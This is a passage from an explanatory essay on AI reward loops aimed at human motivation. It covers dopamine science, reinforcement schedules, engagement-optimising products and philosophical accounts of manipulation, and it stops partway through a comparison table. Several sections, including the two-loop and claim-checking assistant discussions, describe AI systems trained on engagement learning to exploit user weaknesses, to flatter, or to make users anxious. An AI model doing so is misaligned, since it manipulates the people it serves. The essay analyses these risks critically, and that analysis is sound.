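# AI reward loops aimed at human motivation: engagement optimisation, manipulation and safeguards

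## How rewards shape behaviour, in brains and in products

A reward loop is a cycle in which a product prompts an action and rewards it, making the person more likely to repeat it. For example, a phone buzzes, its owner opens an app and sees that a friend has liked their photograph, and they open the app a little more readily next time. Games, social media feeds and chatbots all contain reward loops. Companies usually use them to increase engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent, reactions given and days returned.

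Some people propose that AI systems use well-timed rewards to draw people towards truth, creativity or the common good. They often describe the mechanism as "triggering dopamine", after the brain chemical that popular accounts link with pleasure. Even when the designer thinks the goal is good, such a reward loop works much like the one that keeps people scrolling. It therefore raises the question of manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The case for these loops relies heavily on claims about how reward works in the brain, and many of those claims are less precise than the science behind them.

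### Prediction error

Animals learn from rewards they did not see coming. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps the food the same, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicted everything there was to predict. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, use this result to introduce prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The simplest learning rule with this property is

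V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the reward received, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each prediction error changes V.

If α = 0.2 and an animal expects nothing, a first reward of 1 produces an error of 1 and moves V from 0 to 0.2. The second reward produces an error of 0.8 and moves V to 0.36. After ten rewards V is about 0.89. With a guaranteed reward, the error keeps shrinking towards zero and learning stops. If the reward instead comes at random half the time, V climbs to about 0.5 and fluctuates there, because each reward produces an error of about +0.5 and each missed reward an error of about −0.5. More experience doesn't remove these errors, because the animal can learn only the average. In the experiments reported in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, monkeys saw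 a cue for an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 millilitres of juice. After more than 10,000 trials, each outcome was still 0.15 millilitres above or below the average.

The link to dopamine comes from recordings of single neurons in the midbrain of awake monkeys. Schultz and colleagues describe how, before training, an unexpected drop of juice set off a short burst of firing. The monkey then learned to reach for a lever when a light came on, and juice followed. After several days of this, the burst came at the light and no longer at the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

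The simple rule cannot explain why the burst moves to the light, because it has no clock. Schultz and colleagues use a version that has one, which they take from research on machine learning:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) is now the total reward expected from moment t onwards, δ is the prediction error at that moment, and γ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. In this example, γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived but the expectation rises from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. When the juice arrives as expected, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. When it fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values match the burst, the lack of response and the dip.

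In these equations, r is the reward's value to the animal, not its physical quantity. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice. Bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with them. If people are similar, a designer who hands out badges or praise does not know how much each one is worth to the person receiving it.

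### Wanting and liking

None of this shows that dopamine causes pleasure. Most researchers in the 1980s thought it did, including the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how their own experiments contradicted this view and changed their minds. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an observer can measure liking separately from whether the animal seeks out the food. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution went into their mouths. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them like it more.

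Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the pull towards a reward, and not liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. In one study that the review describes, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose and one that delivered saline. They pressed the cocaine button more, but insisted that both were placebo and that they had pressed them equally.

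The review is a defence of a theory by the people who proposed it, and its account of addiction has rivals. One school holds that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and distress; another holds that drug use is a choice like other choices. The narrower claim, that dopamine is not the substance of pleasure, rests on firmer ground, with evidence from rats and people and from both raising and lowering dopamine. It has a plain consequence for products. A person may return to an app more and more often while enjoying it no more than before, so a count of visits cannot tell the two cases apart. (Experiments on feeds have since compared what people click with what they say they value.)

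### Schedules and variable reward

Long before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron, psychologists knew that the pattern of rewards matters as well as their size. The standard work is Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*. Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence, such as food, makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and a schedule is the rule that decides which actions earn it. Most of the subjects were hungry pigeons that pecked a key for grain. Under a ratio schedule the grain depends on the number of pecks. Under an interval schedule it goes to the first peck after a certain time has passed, and extra pecks in the meantime earn nothing. Either kind can be fixed or variable:

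| Schedule | What earns the food |
|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth peck |
| Variable ratio | A peck after an unpredictable number of pecks, with a set average |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after a set time |
| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable time, with a set average |

In one experiment, Ferster and Skinner switched pigeons from a variable ratio averaging 360 pecks per reward to a fixed ratio of exactly 360. The birds began to pause for long periods after each reward. By the third session, one bird had slowed to only 250 pecks in the last 70 minutes. Returning the birds to a variable ratio removed the longer pauses. On the fixed ratio, a bird that has just eaten always faces 360 more pecks, whereas on the variable ratio its next meal might be one peck away.

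The other experiment linked two boxes by wire. Whenever the first bird earned food, the apparatus made food available for the second bird's next peck. Both birds began on a variable interval schedule, and then the first moved to a variable ratio, so that its own pecking determined how soon food came. By the fourth session it was pecking two to three times a second. Its partner, with food available just as often and as unpredictably, pecked slightly less than once a second. Tying food to the number of pecks therefore drove up the rate, which unpredictability alone did not do.

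Popular accounts tend to merge these effects and leave out the failures. In the second linked pair, the bird on the variable ratio slowed after the switch and gave up during a stretch that required 1,980 pecks. After a second attempt, it pecked at about the same rate as its partner. Ferster and Skinner also note that birds stop pecking if the average number of pecks required per reward gets too high. Variable ratios can sustain a high rate of behaviour for very little reward, though not in every animal. Skinner called them "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*.

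Variable reward, in the looser sense that product designers use, means any reward that comes unpredictably. Prediction error alone does not explain why such rewards are attractive, because in the worked example the rule favours the certain reward, with a value of 1, over the uncertain one, with an expected value of 0.5. Wanting may explain their appeal. Robinson and Berridge report that rats approach a cue more eagerly when it precedes a reward half the time than when it precedes one every time. Uncertainty seems to make a cue more attractive even though the cue predicts the reward less reliably. There is also some evidence that the effects last. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* cites an experiment in which animals with a history of variable-ratio rewards later took more risks than animals with a history of fixed ones.

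### From pigeons to posts

Likes, matches and messages arrive irregularly. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Jonathan Badeen, a cofounder of the dating app Tinder, said that behaviourist research of this kind inspired its algorithms. But irregular feedback is not necessarily the result of a schedule that someone has tuned, since friends post and respond at odd times anyway. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule. Checking for messages is also closer to an interval schedule, because checking twice as often does not bring twice as many messages.

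There is better evidence for the plainer claim that people learn from social rewards online. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They applied a theory of how animals pace their lever-pressing, which holds that an animal should act faster when the average rate of reward is higher, because it loses more by waiting. As the theory predicts, Instagram users posted sooner when likes had been plentiful. The gap between posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high. On the forums the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, a model with reward learning fit the data better than one in which each person posted at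 a steady pace.

Popular users may post more for many reasons, so Lindström and colleagues added an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 participants posted memes and received likes that the experimenters controlled. Gaps between posts were about 11 per cent longer when each post drew 0 to 9 likes than when it drew 10 to 19. That supports a causal effect, though a modest one in an artificial setting. The experiment varied how many likes people got but not how unpredictable the likes were, so it does not test the slot-machine comparison. It also covered only posting, while most of what people do on a feed is reading and scrolling.

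Even for posting, reward is only part of the explanation. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best model combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and it outperformed the model of Lindström and colleagues. People who posted most often relied more on habit. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reducing rewards would help heavy users less than one might hope. Turner and colleagues found no relation between their measures of reward learning or habit and users' happiness, so the data do not support the idea that learning from likes is in itself a sign of harm.

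Brain imaging provides a little more evidence. In the study most directly about likes, Sherman and colleagues showed adolescents photographs in a simulated Instagram. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that photographs with many likes went with more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, than photographs with few. Lindström and colleagues cite other imaging studies in which social rewards engage much the same mechanisms as food or money. But these scans track blood flow and oxygen, so they do not measure dopamine itself.

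### What "triggering dopamine" can mean

A product provides even less evidence about dopamine than a scanner does. It records taps, pauses, messages and return visits, but not dopamine, which researchers measure in living people with radioactive tracers. Someone who says that an app triggers dopamine can defensibly infer only that the app delivers something the person values and did not fully expect, or a cue that predicts it, and that dopamine neurons probably respond as they do in monkeys. Saying that "the app rewards people unpredictably" usually conveys as much without making a claim about dopamine.

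The phrase cannot mean that the app delivers pleasure, for the reasons Robinson and Berridge give. A dopamine response by itself does not show addiction either. The monkeys' neurons fired for a morsel of apple, and a response that accompanies ordinary learning cannot distinguish a compulsion from an ordinary preference. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, addiction requires a lasting increase in the system's sensitivity, which only some people develop. They estimate that even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try it become addicted.

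Dopamine can still do harm. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Robinson and Berridge now think some vulnerable people may reach a similar state through behaviour alone. That is a reason to study which users of a product lose control, which a scan of a typical user looking at likes would not reveal.

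In the monkeys, the dopamine response moved from the juice to the light that signalled it. Attempts to attach dopamine to truth or creativity could fail in a similar way. A person who receives a badge for checking a fact may come to want the badge, or the notification before it, without caring any more about facts.

### Two loops

Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's behaviour to increase measured engagement. A company can do this by hand, for example by trying two wordings of a notification and keeping the one that brings more people back. It can also have an AI system do it, in which case the system is learning as well as the user.

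A student submits a paragraph to a chatbot that tutors people in writing, the chatbot praises it, and the student submits another. This is the loop described so far, in which the product rewards the person and the person learns. But the student also taps a thumbs-up or comes back the next day, and the developer may use those reactions to train the chatbot. The reactions then become its training reward, the score that training pushes an AI system to raise, and the chatbot changes. Lindström and colleagues point out that most earlier work applying reinforcement learning to social media data aimed to improve the software, for instance by training recommender systems, rather than to explain its users' behaviour.

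The same mathematics can describe both learners, but r means something different in each. For the student, r is how much they value the praise, while for the chatbot it is a number that somebody chose. Schultz and colleagues point out that design goals determine what counts as reward in an engineered system. A thumbs-up is at best a proxy for a goal that the developer cannot measure directly, such as better writing.

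Either loop can run without the other. A mechanical slot machine rewards its players but learns nothing from them, while a spam filter learns from the messages people mark but gives them no particular reward for marking. When the loops run together, the system can arrive at patterns of reward that no designer chose. Suppose students return more often after irregular praise than after steady praise. Training on return visits would then favour irregular praise, even if nobody at the company knew of Ferster and Skinner's research. The tutor's designer may sincerely want students to write better, but training can't take that goal into account if its reward counts only visits. Experiments on training with user feedback are needed to establish how far this happens in real systems.

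## The case for AI that rewards truth, creativity and the common good

A well-meant reward loop is one built to move people towards a goal its designer thinks good. Its defenders usually start from the products people already use. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said that the company's creators had wanted as much of users' time and attention as possible, and that likes and comments gave people "a little dopamine hit". The journalist Simon Parkin, in *Pressing the right buttons* (2018), found a start-up selling much the same technique to makers of apps for running, dieting and repaying loans. Defenders argue that if products steer motivation anyway, a developer with good aims who refuses to build reward loops only leaves them to developers with worse aims.

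No design is neutral. In CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), Tristan Harris, a former Google product manager, said that technology companies want people to use their products in particular ways and for long periods because that is how they make money. But even a developer with no money at stake influences users. When a user finishes a task, an assistant can praise them, suggest another task or stop, and each choice makes some later behaviour more likely. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that, at scale, recommender systems affect what people notice and chatbots affect how they deal with uncertainty and authority. This doesn't prove that AI should use rewards to encourage better behaviour. Harris accepts that no design is neutral, but he wants companies to stop competing for attention rather than aim the same techniques at better goals.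 Some designs also push users much harder than others, even if none is neutral.

A defender can add that leaving people to follow their impulses does not protect their interests. Daniel Faggella, in an essay for Emerj, the AI research firm he founded, describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and texture resemble a female's. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it draws a stronger response than the thing the response evolved for. Faggella sees pornography, social media and video games as human versions. But the rewards this kind of AI would offer, such as a badge for checking facts, are artificial stimuli too.

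Rewards differ in value from person to person and moment to moment, as the monkeys' bids for juice showed. A good teacher knows which pupil needs praise and which needs a harder problem. An AI system might learn the same about millions of people from how each one responds.

The moral case rests on the gap between what people do and what they wish they did. Many more people wish they went to the gym every day than actually go. A reward loop that gets them there helps them do something they have already chosen. The argument is weaker when the user never asked to become more truthful or public-spirited. It then also depends on the premise that the designer is entitled to choose the goal, and people disagree far more about the common good than about exercise.

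### Habit design for good ends

These ideas are older than today's AI. B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford, helped to found the study of persuasive technology with his 2003 book of that name. In his model, a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt occur at the same time. In *Tiny Habits* (2019), he advises people to make the action very small, attach it to an existing routine and celebrate immediately afterwards. People give themselves this reward, so no company has to decide when they deserve it.

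Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) leaves that decision to the product. In his cycle, a trigger leads to an action, then a variable reward, and then an investment by the user, such as data or effort, that makes the next round more likely. Eyal told Android Developers that he wanted to use the psychology behind products like Facebook and YouTube to build good habits. The book's case studies are a Bible app and a fitness app. Its ethical test for makers is whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves users' lives. A maker can sincerely believe that a product improves users' lives and be wrong. The Guardian's *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (2017) describes designers paying up to $1,700 for a course that Eyal organised, and calls what they learned there manipulation.

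The game designer Jane McGonigal addresses the common good more directly. In *Reality Is Broken* (2011), she argues that games offer clear goals, satisfying work and a sense of belonging to something larger, all of which ordinary life often lacks, and that designers should bring these into real problems. She worked on *World Without Oil*, a 2007 game whose players documented how they would live through an oil shortage. Much of the reward in that game comes from the activity and the other players. This differs from adding badges to a task people find dull, although both are often called gamification.

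### Proposals that name dopamine

The most developed proposal to invoke dopamine explicitly came from Dopamine Labs, a Californian start-up that Ramsay Brown and Dalton Combs founded after studying neuroscience together. Its software worked inside other companies' apps. In a running app, for example, when a user finished a run, the app queried Dopamine Labs' AI, which estimated whether congratulations would surprise that person at that moment. If so, the app showed a badge or digital confetti. Otherwise, it showed nothing.

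The learning rule for prediction error doesn't fully support this account. Suppose praise is worth 1 to a runner, who expects 0.1 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday, and the app will praise only one of the two runs. Praise on Monday produces an error of +0.9, and its absence on Tuesday an error of −0.9. Praise on Tuesday instead produces +0.1, and its absence on Monday −0.1. The errors sum to zero under both plans, because better timing increases the pleasant surprise and the disappointment by the same amount. The method therefore needs another assumption, for example that a big pleasant surprise strengthens a habit more than a big disappointment weakens it, which may be true but doesn't follow from the rule.

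Brown told Parkin that people using the running app ran 30 per cent more often on average. He also claimed an 11 per cent rise in food tracking, a 14 per cent improvement in how often borrowers repaid small loans on time or early, and a 167 per cent improvement in how often young people on an anti-bullying app sent one another encouraging messages. In FEED's *Dalton Combs, Boundless Mind*, a 2018 interview that uses the company's later name, Combs said that an app for patients recovering from cardiovascular surgery had increased their walking time by 60 per cent. These are the company's own figures for its product, and the interviews give no sample sizes, comparison groups or follow-up periods. Most of the figures also measure only what people did in the apps, so they don't show whether people who tracked their food ate better or whether the encouraging messages were sincere.

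Both founders took ethics seriously enough to turn away business. Brown said the company had refused betting firms and makers of free-to-play games, and Combs described a score for how well a client's aims matched its users' interests. Combs also defended the tools more broadly. He thought the danger lay in a few large companies having them to themselves, and that once everyone had them, informed users would pick the products that changed them in ways they wanted. Yet in the same FEED interview he said that the adjustments look "very subliminal to the user", and people can hardly choose between influences they do not notice. Wolfram Schultz, whose recordings of monkeys' neurons underlie much of the science, told Parkin that he did not accuse such companies of doing harm, but warned that training people to release dopamine for certain actions might leave some unable to get away from the system.

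The company's technology moved into workplace health in 2019, when Thrive Global, Arianna Huffington's wellness company, bought it and announced that the software learned when and how to reward "every unique user". In 2024, *AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*, by Huffington and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, argued that AI could change health habits through "hyper-personalization". They planned an AI health coach. One example in The Hill's *Altman, Huffington launching AI health coach* is a reminder to go to bed early before a morning flight, which is personal advice that doesn't depend on a theory of dopamine. On a much smaller scale, Screenwise's *I Used Dopamine-Based Reinforcement Learning to Fix Screen Time Problems* describes an app in which children earn a reward by answering multiplication questions.

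Brown and Combs sold a working product, so the general method is more than speculation. But none of these proposals describes a loop for truth or creativity in enough detail for someone else to build it, and no published design or trial of one appears in these accounts. The encouraging messages come closest to the common good, and the evidence for them is one percentage in a newspaper interview.

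### Faggella's fear of satisfaction

Faggella worries more about products that satisfy people than about those that leave them unsatisfied, which is most critics' complaint about addictive products. At present, he writes, people's attempts to feel relaxed, entertained or admired sometimes fail because a show bores them or music doesn't calm them. He expects AI and virtual reality to "close" the human reward circuit by generating whatever experience produces the feeling a person wants. In a simulation, a user could win an election or found a science in an afternoon, before a crowd whose praise feels genuine. Because tastes differ, each person would end up in a world built for an "audience of one".

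Faggella allows that such people might be happy, but he objects that they would contribute nothing and would depend entirely on whoever ran the machines, who could unplug them or exploit them for data. He thinks policy should aim for civilisation to survive, with citizens who can further their own interests. Someone who puts well-being first could accept most of his forecast without sharing his alarm, but anyone who does share it has a reason to want AI that rewards work and cooperation instead of escape.

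For the nearer future, the Emerj essay suggests publicly funding AI and virtual reality that keep people productive, and taxing, limiting time on or banning purely escapist products. Faggella concedes that many policies have the opposite of their intended effect. He also quotes Eyal, who thinks companies will correct themselves. Eyal's example is that carmakers fitted seat belts 17 years before the law required them, because customers wanted to stay alive. That example supports his view only where customers can see the danger and prefer to avoid it, and someone satisfied with life in a virtual world may not want protection from it.

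In the longer run, Faggella would change the drives themselves. He imagines brain-computer interfaces or other enhancements that would let people feel steadily happy without losing the will to work, remove jealousy, or add new drives towards understanding and control. He thought this unlikely within five years but possibly commonplace within two decades. He also wants an international body to oversee it, since groups of people with very different drives might fight. This is a much larger step than rewarding good behaviour, because a person can ignore a badge or delete an app, but someone with an altered drive would judge the change using the motives it gave them. The essay offers no detailed design for rewarding good behaviour or for altering drives.

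### Positive attractors

*Positive Alignment* starts from the AI system's behaviour rather than the user's brain. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid harm. Laukkonen and colleagues, including staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argue that the field has focused on preventing harm and now also needs to support human flourishing. They compare this to the rise of positive psychology, which added the study of what makes lives go well to the study of mental illness.

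They explain the idea with attractors, states towards which a system tends to settle, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In this picture, a chatbot's possible behaviours form a landscape. Some hollows are failures, such as manipulation or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy). Safety training puts ridges around these hollows, but a chatbot that stays out of them may still settle anywhere on the plain between, where it does no obvious harm and little good. Positive alignment would add hollows that represent behaviour that supports flourishing. They hope that a chatbot that settled in one would avoid flattery without a separate rule against it.

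The landscape is an illustration, and the paper reports no experiment showing that training can shape an AI system this way. Its main support is another comparison with psychology, where work on people's strengths has also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The landscape does make clear that a list of prohibitions covers only the failures somebody thought of, whereas a system with a good aim might behave well in situations nobody foresaw. A system with a badly chosen aim might pursue it in those situations too.

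The authors name engagement hacking among the failures that their approach might address better. They trace the problem to training on people's preferences, which can work against people's well-being. Users may prefer flattery to truth, a quick answer to understanding, or a pleasant conversation to an insight, and a system that learns only from their preferences will give them what they prefer.

Their technical programme covers every stage of a model's development and use. Developers would first write tests for flourishing and moral reasoning, then add more examples of cooperative and ethically serious discussion to the training data. Later training would score qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, so that a gain in one could not hide a loss in another. It would also use records of long relationships between users and AI systems, from which a model could learn when to resist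 a passing wish that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goal. The model would remember those goals between conversations. They also want studies that follow users over time to measure whether an assistant builds their skills or makes them dependent. Such studies are slow, so the programme also includes quicker measures, such as whether a user can later do the task alone.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose changing an AI system's training reward and the data it learns from. They do not propose dopamine loops or any other schedule of rewards for users. They also separate guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else imposes. However, their quicker signs of flourishing are proxies, a difficulty they share with the builders of reward loops. They warn that training towards a single proxy for well-being may distort well-being itself, and using several proxies reduces that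 risk without removing it.

### An assistant that rewards checking a claim

Consider an assistant that works inside a social media app and rewards people for checking claims before they share them. A check counts when the user opens a source other than the one making the claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unclear. Each part of the design is open to a different dispute:

| Part | Choice in this design | What people dispute |
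|---|---|---|
| Goal | Users hold more accurate beliefs | Whether the developer or the user should set the goal |
| Measure | The number of checks | Whether recorded behaviour shows what people value |
| Reward | Praise or a badge after some checks | Whether it gets round their judgement, and whether checking outlasts it |
| Adaptation | The assistant learns which rewards bring more checks | What else it learns from users' reactions, and whether users come to depend on it |
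| Control | The developer sets the rules; the user can switch rewards off | Which safeguards and laws should bind the developer |

The assistant starts by choosing praise, a badge or nothing at random each time a user checks a claim, and recording whether she checks the next one. Suppose that after 50 trials of each, she has checked the next claim 20 times after praise, 15 after a badge and 10 after nothing. Praise seems to raise her chance of checking again from 20 to 40 per cent, so the assistant uses it more, but still tries the alternatives occasionally in case she tires of it. Its training reward is 1 if she checks the next claim and 0 if she doesn't. With more data, it can also account for the hour, the topic and the time since her last reward.

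So far the assistant has learned to get users to check claims, which is only part of the goal. In 20 minutes a user might check ten trivial claims at two minutes each, or one difficult claim about a vaccine. Under this measure, the first earns ten points and the second earns one. An assistant that can also suggest what to check will therefore tend to suggest trivial claims.

A better measure would score accuracy. The user could state a probability p that the claim is true and receive 1 − (p − o)² points, where o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Someone who is 70 per cent sure and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 points. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, she can expect only 0.7. The rule, which statisticians know as the Brier score, thus rewards honest doubt. But a user can still collect full marks by choosing claims she already knows to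 be true, and somebody has to decide the value of o. For the boiling point of water that is easy. For a disputed claim about immigration or a war, whoever writes the answers decides which beliefs earn a reward. (Trials have since tested simpler payments for accuracy.)

Creative work doesn't have even a disputed set of right answers, so an assistant for poets would probably rely on praise. Morgan and Ackerman, in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* (2026), think praise is riskiest in creative work. Such work requires people to share unfinished and personal ideas and to stay open to suggestions, which may make them easier to influence. Constant approval also removes the criticism that would improve the work. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments, but it gives designers reason not to assume that a reward loop suited to fact-checking would be safe for poetry.

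Much depends on who controls the system. In one version of the claim-checking assistant, the user sets the goal, perhaps to stop sharing articles she hasn't read. She can see why she received each reward, and the rewards fade as her habit takes hold. In another, the developer chooses the goal and the accepted answers, hides the experiments, and earns more from advertising the longer she stays. Both versions could use the same learning method and show her identical praise.

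## The case that such rewards are manipulation

A critic of the claim-checking assistant can agree that checking claims is a good habit and still object to how the assistant instils it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asks what becomes of our self-respect when others steer so many of our choices towards what they see, "perhaps rightly", as our best interest. On this view, a user who now checks claims because an algorithm found the right moments to praise her may be better informed, but she has lost some of her say in what kind of person she becomes.

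Whether that is manipulation depends on which definition is used, and philosophers disagree about the definition. Three versions of the assistant show where they disagree. In each, the assistant learns when praise or a badge makes a user more likely to check the next claim. In the hidden version, the user sees the praise but isn't told that the assistant times it to change her behaviour. In the disclosed version, the developer turns the rewards on by default, and a notice explains how they work and how to switch them off. In the chosen version, the user wanted help with checking claims and turned the rewards on herself, knowing how they work.

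### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the other person is trying to do. The vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and weaknesses specific to one person.

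The hidden version is intentional and covert. Whether it exploits a vulnerability depends on what the assistant has learned. If it praises the user after a difficult check, it may just be telling her that she did well. If it saves its praise for eleven at night, when she responds most because she is lonely, it is exploiting a weakness. The developer might never find out which is happening, because the assistant records only that praise at eleven works.

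The article's closest real cases come from ride-hailing. Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off how near they were to an earnings goal, and Lyft gave stars and badges for completing challenges. Susser and colleagues don't call all such practices manipulation, because many workers probably understand what the companies are doing.

They do hold that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards their own goals, because it damages how they make decisions. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Even if that is right, the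 developer of the hidden version has withheld something the user would probably want to know.

The definition fits open manipulation less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples, which people can hardly fail to notice. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation too. A streak counter exerts this kind of pressure, because a user who has checked a claim 40 days in a row can see exactly what she will lose by skipping a day. Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation or guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, but that doesn't fit a streak counter, which works only if the user sees it.

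### Falling short of ideals

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting.

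Noggle discusses a story in which Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire he had no reason to have. A psychologist might use the same technique to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs, and Noggle calls that therapy. On his account, being aware of the influence doesn't stop it from being manipulation, because a person can know that someone is tempting her and still give in.

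By this standard, even secretly rewarding users for checking claims is not manipulation if the developer sincerely thinks they already believe they should check and merely lack the motivation. It becomes manipulation if the developer knows that a user sees no reason to check, because the aim is then to give her a desire that doesn't match her beliefs. Lavish praise for a trivial check may also be manipulation if the developer thinks it will make her prouder than she should be. A developer can manipulate even a user who chose the rewards, for example by using them to tempt her to stay in the app when the developer thinks she has good reason to go to bed.

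Noggle accepts the awkward result that, on this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, a developer who is confident but mistaken about the truth would not be manipulating anyone either. Noggle also concedes that outsiders can seldom tell what an influencer intends, and suggests encouraging people to examine their own motives. That gives little protection to the users of a company's product, who would have to trust the company to judge its own motives honestly.

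### Failing to engage reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein helped to popularise the nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. His *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree and keeps the definition from covering a friend's cheerful tone of voice. Suppose officials warn that neglecting some precaution triples the risk of death from heart disease, when the risk rises only from 1 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but its wording is meant to alarm. Sunstein counts it as mild manipulation, which might be justified if it saves lives.

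The claim-checking assistant is an odd case because it rewards reflective behaviour. A user who compares two sources is deliberating about the claim, but she may not have deliberated about whether to spend her evening comparing sources. A badge that appears when she is most responsive gives her no reason to check another claim, whereas a message telling her that two of the last five posts she shared were false gives her a reason she can weigh.

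Sunstein adds an argument from welfare, which he traces to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. People usually know their own circumstances, tastes and values better than anyone who tries to steer them. He grants that someone who cares only about welfare should welcome a manipulator who is kind, knows everything and never makes mistakes. An assistant with a year's record of a user's reactions falls short of that standard, because the record shows what makes her check claims but not whether another 20 minutes of checking would do her more good than phoning her sister.

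### Criteria for an AI system

These accounts were written mainly with human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how to recognise manipulation that no designer intended, and analyse it in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a user if doing so would raise its training reward. All three versions of the assistant have this incentive because their training reward depends on what the user does next.

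Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, without implying consciousness. Under one test they discuss, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goal at least as well as any alternative. While the assistant is choosing rewards at random, its choices don't depend on any such expectation. It passes the test once it picks praise because praise has brought the most further checks. This is a low bar, since a simple tally is enough to meet it. The period over which the system counts its reward matters more. An assistant that counts only the next check gains little from changing the user gradually, but one that counts a year's checks could gain by making her anxious about everything she reads, if anxious people check more.

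Harm is difficult to measure because it requires a comparison with how the user would have fared otherwise. Her opinions would have changed without the assistant too. If she checks more claims and her politics shift, the developer cannot call the shift a harm or a benefit without taking a side. (The European Union's AI Act also makes significant harm part of its ban on manipulative systems.)

Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. A student who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics has assented. A user who reads the assistant's notice, dislikes it and never gets round to finding the switch hasn't assented. But the same paper describes coercion as leaving a person with only one acceptable option, which a badge doesn't do. In her case, a disclosed badge seems to fit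 neither category.

| Account | Hidden version | Disclosed version | Chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulation if it exploits a weakness | Depends on whether the user really understands the influence | Usually not manipulation |
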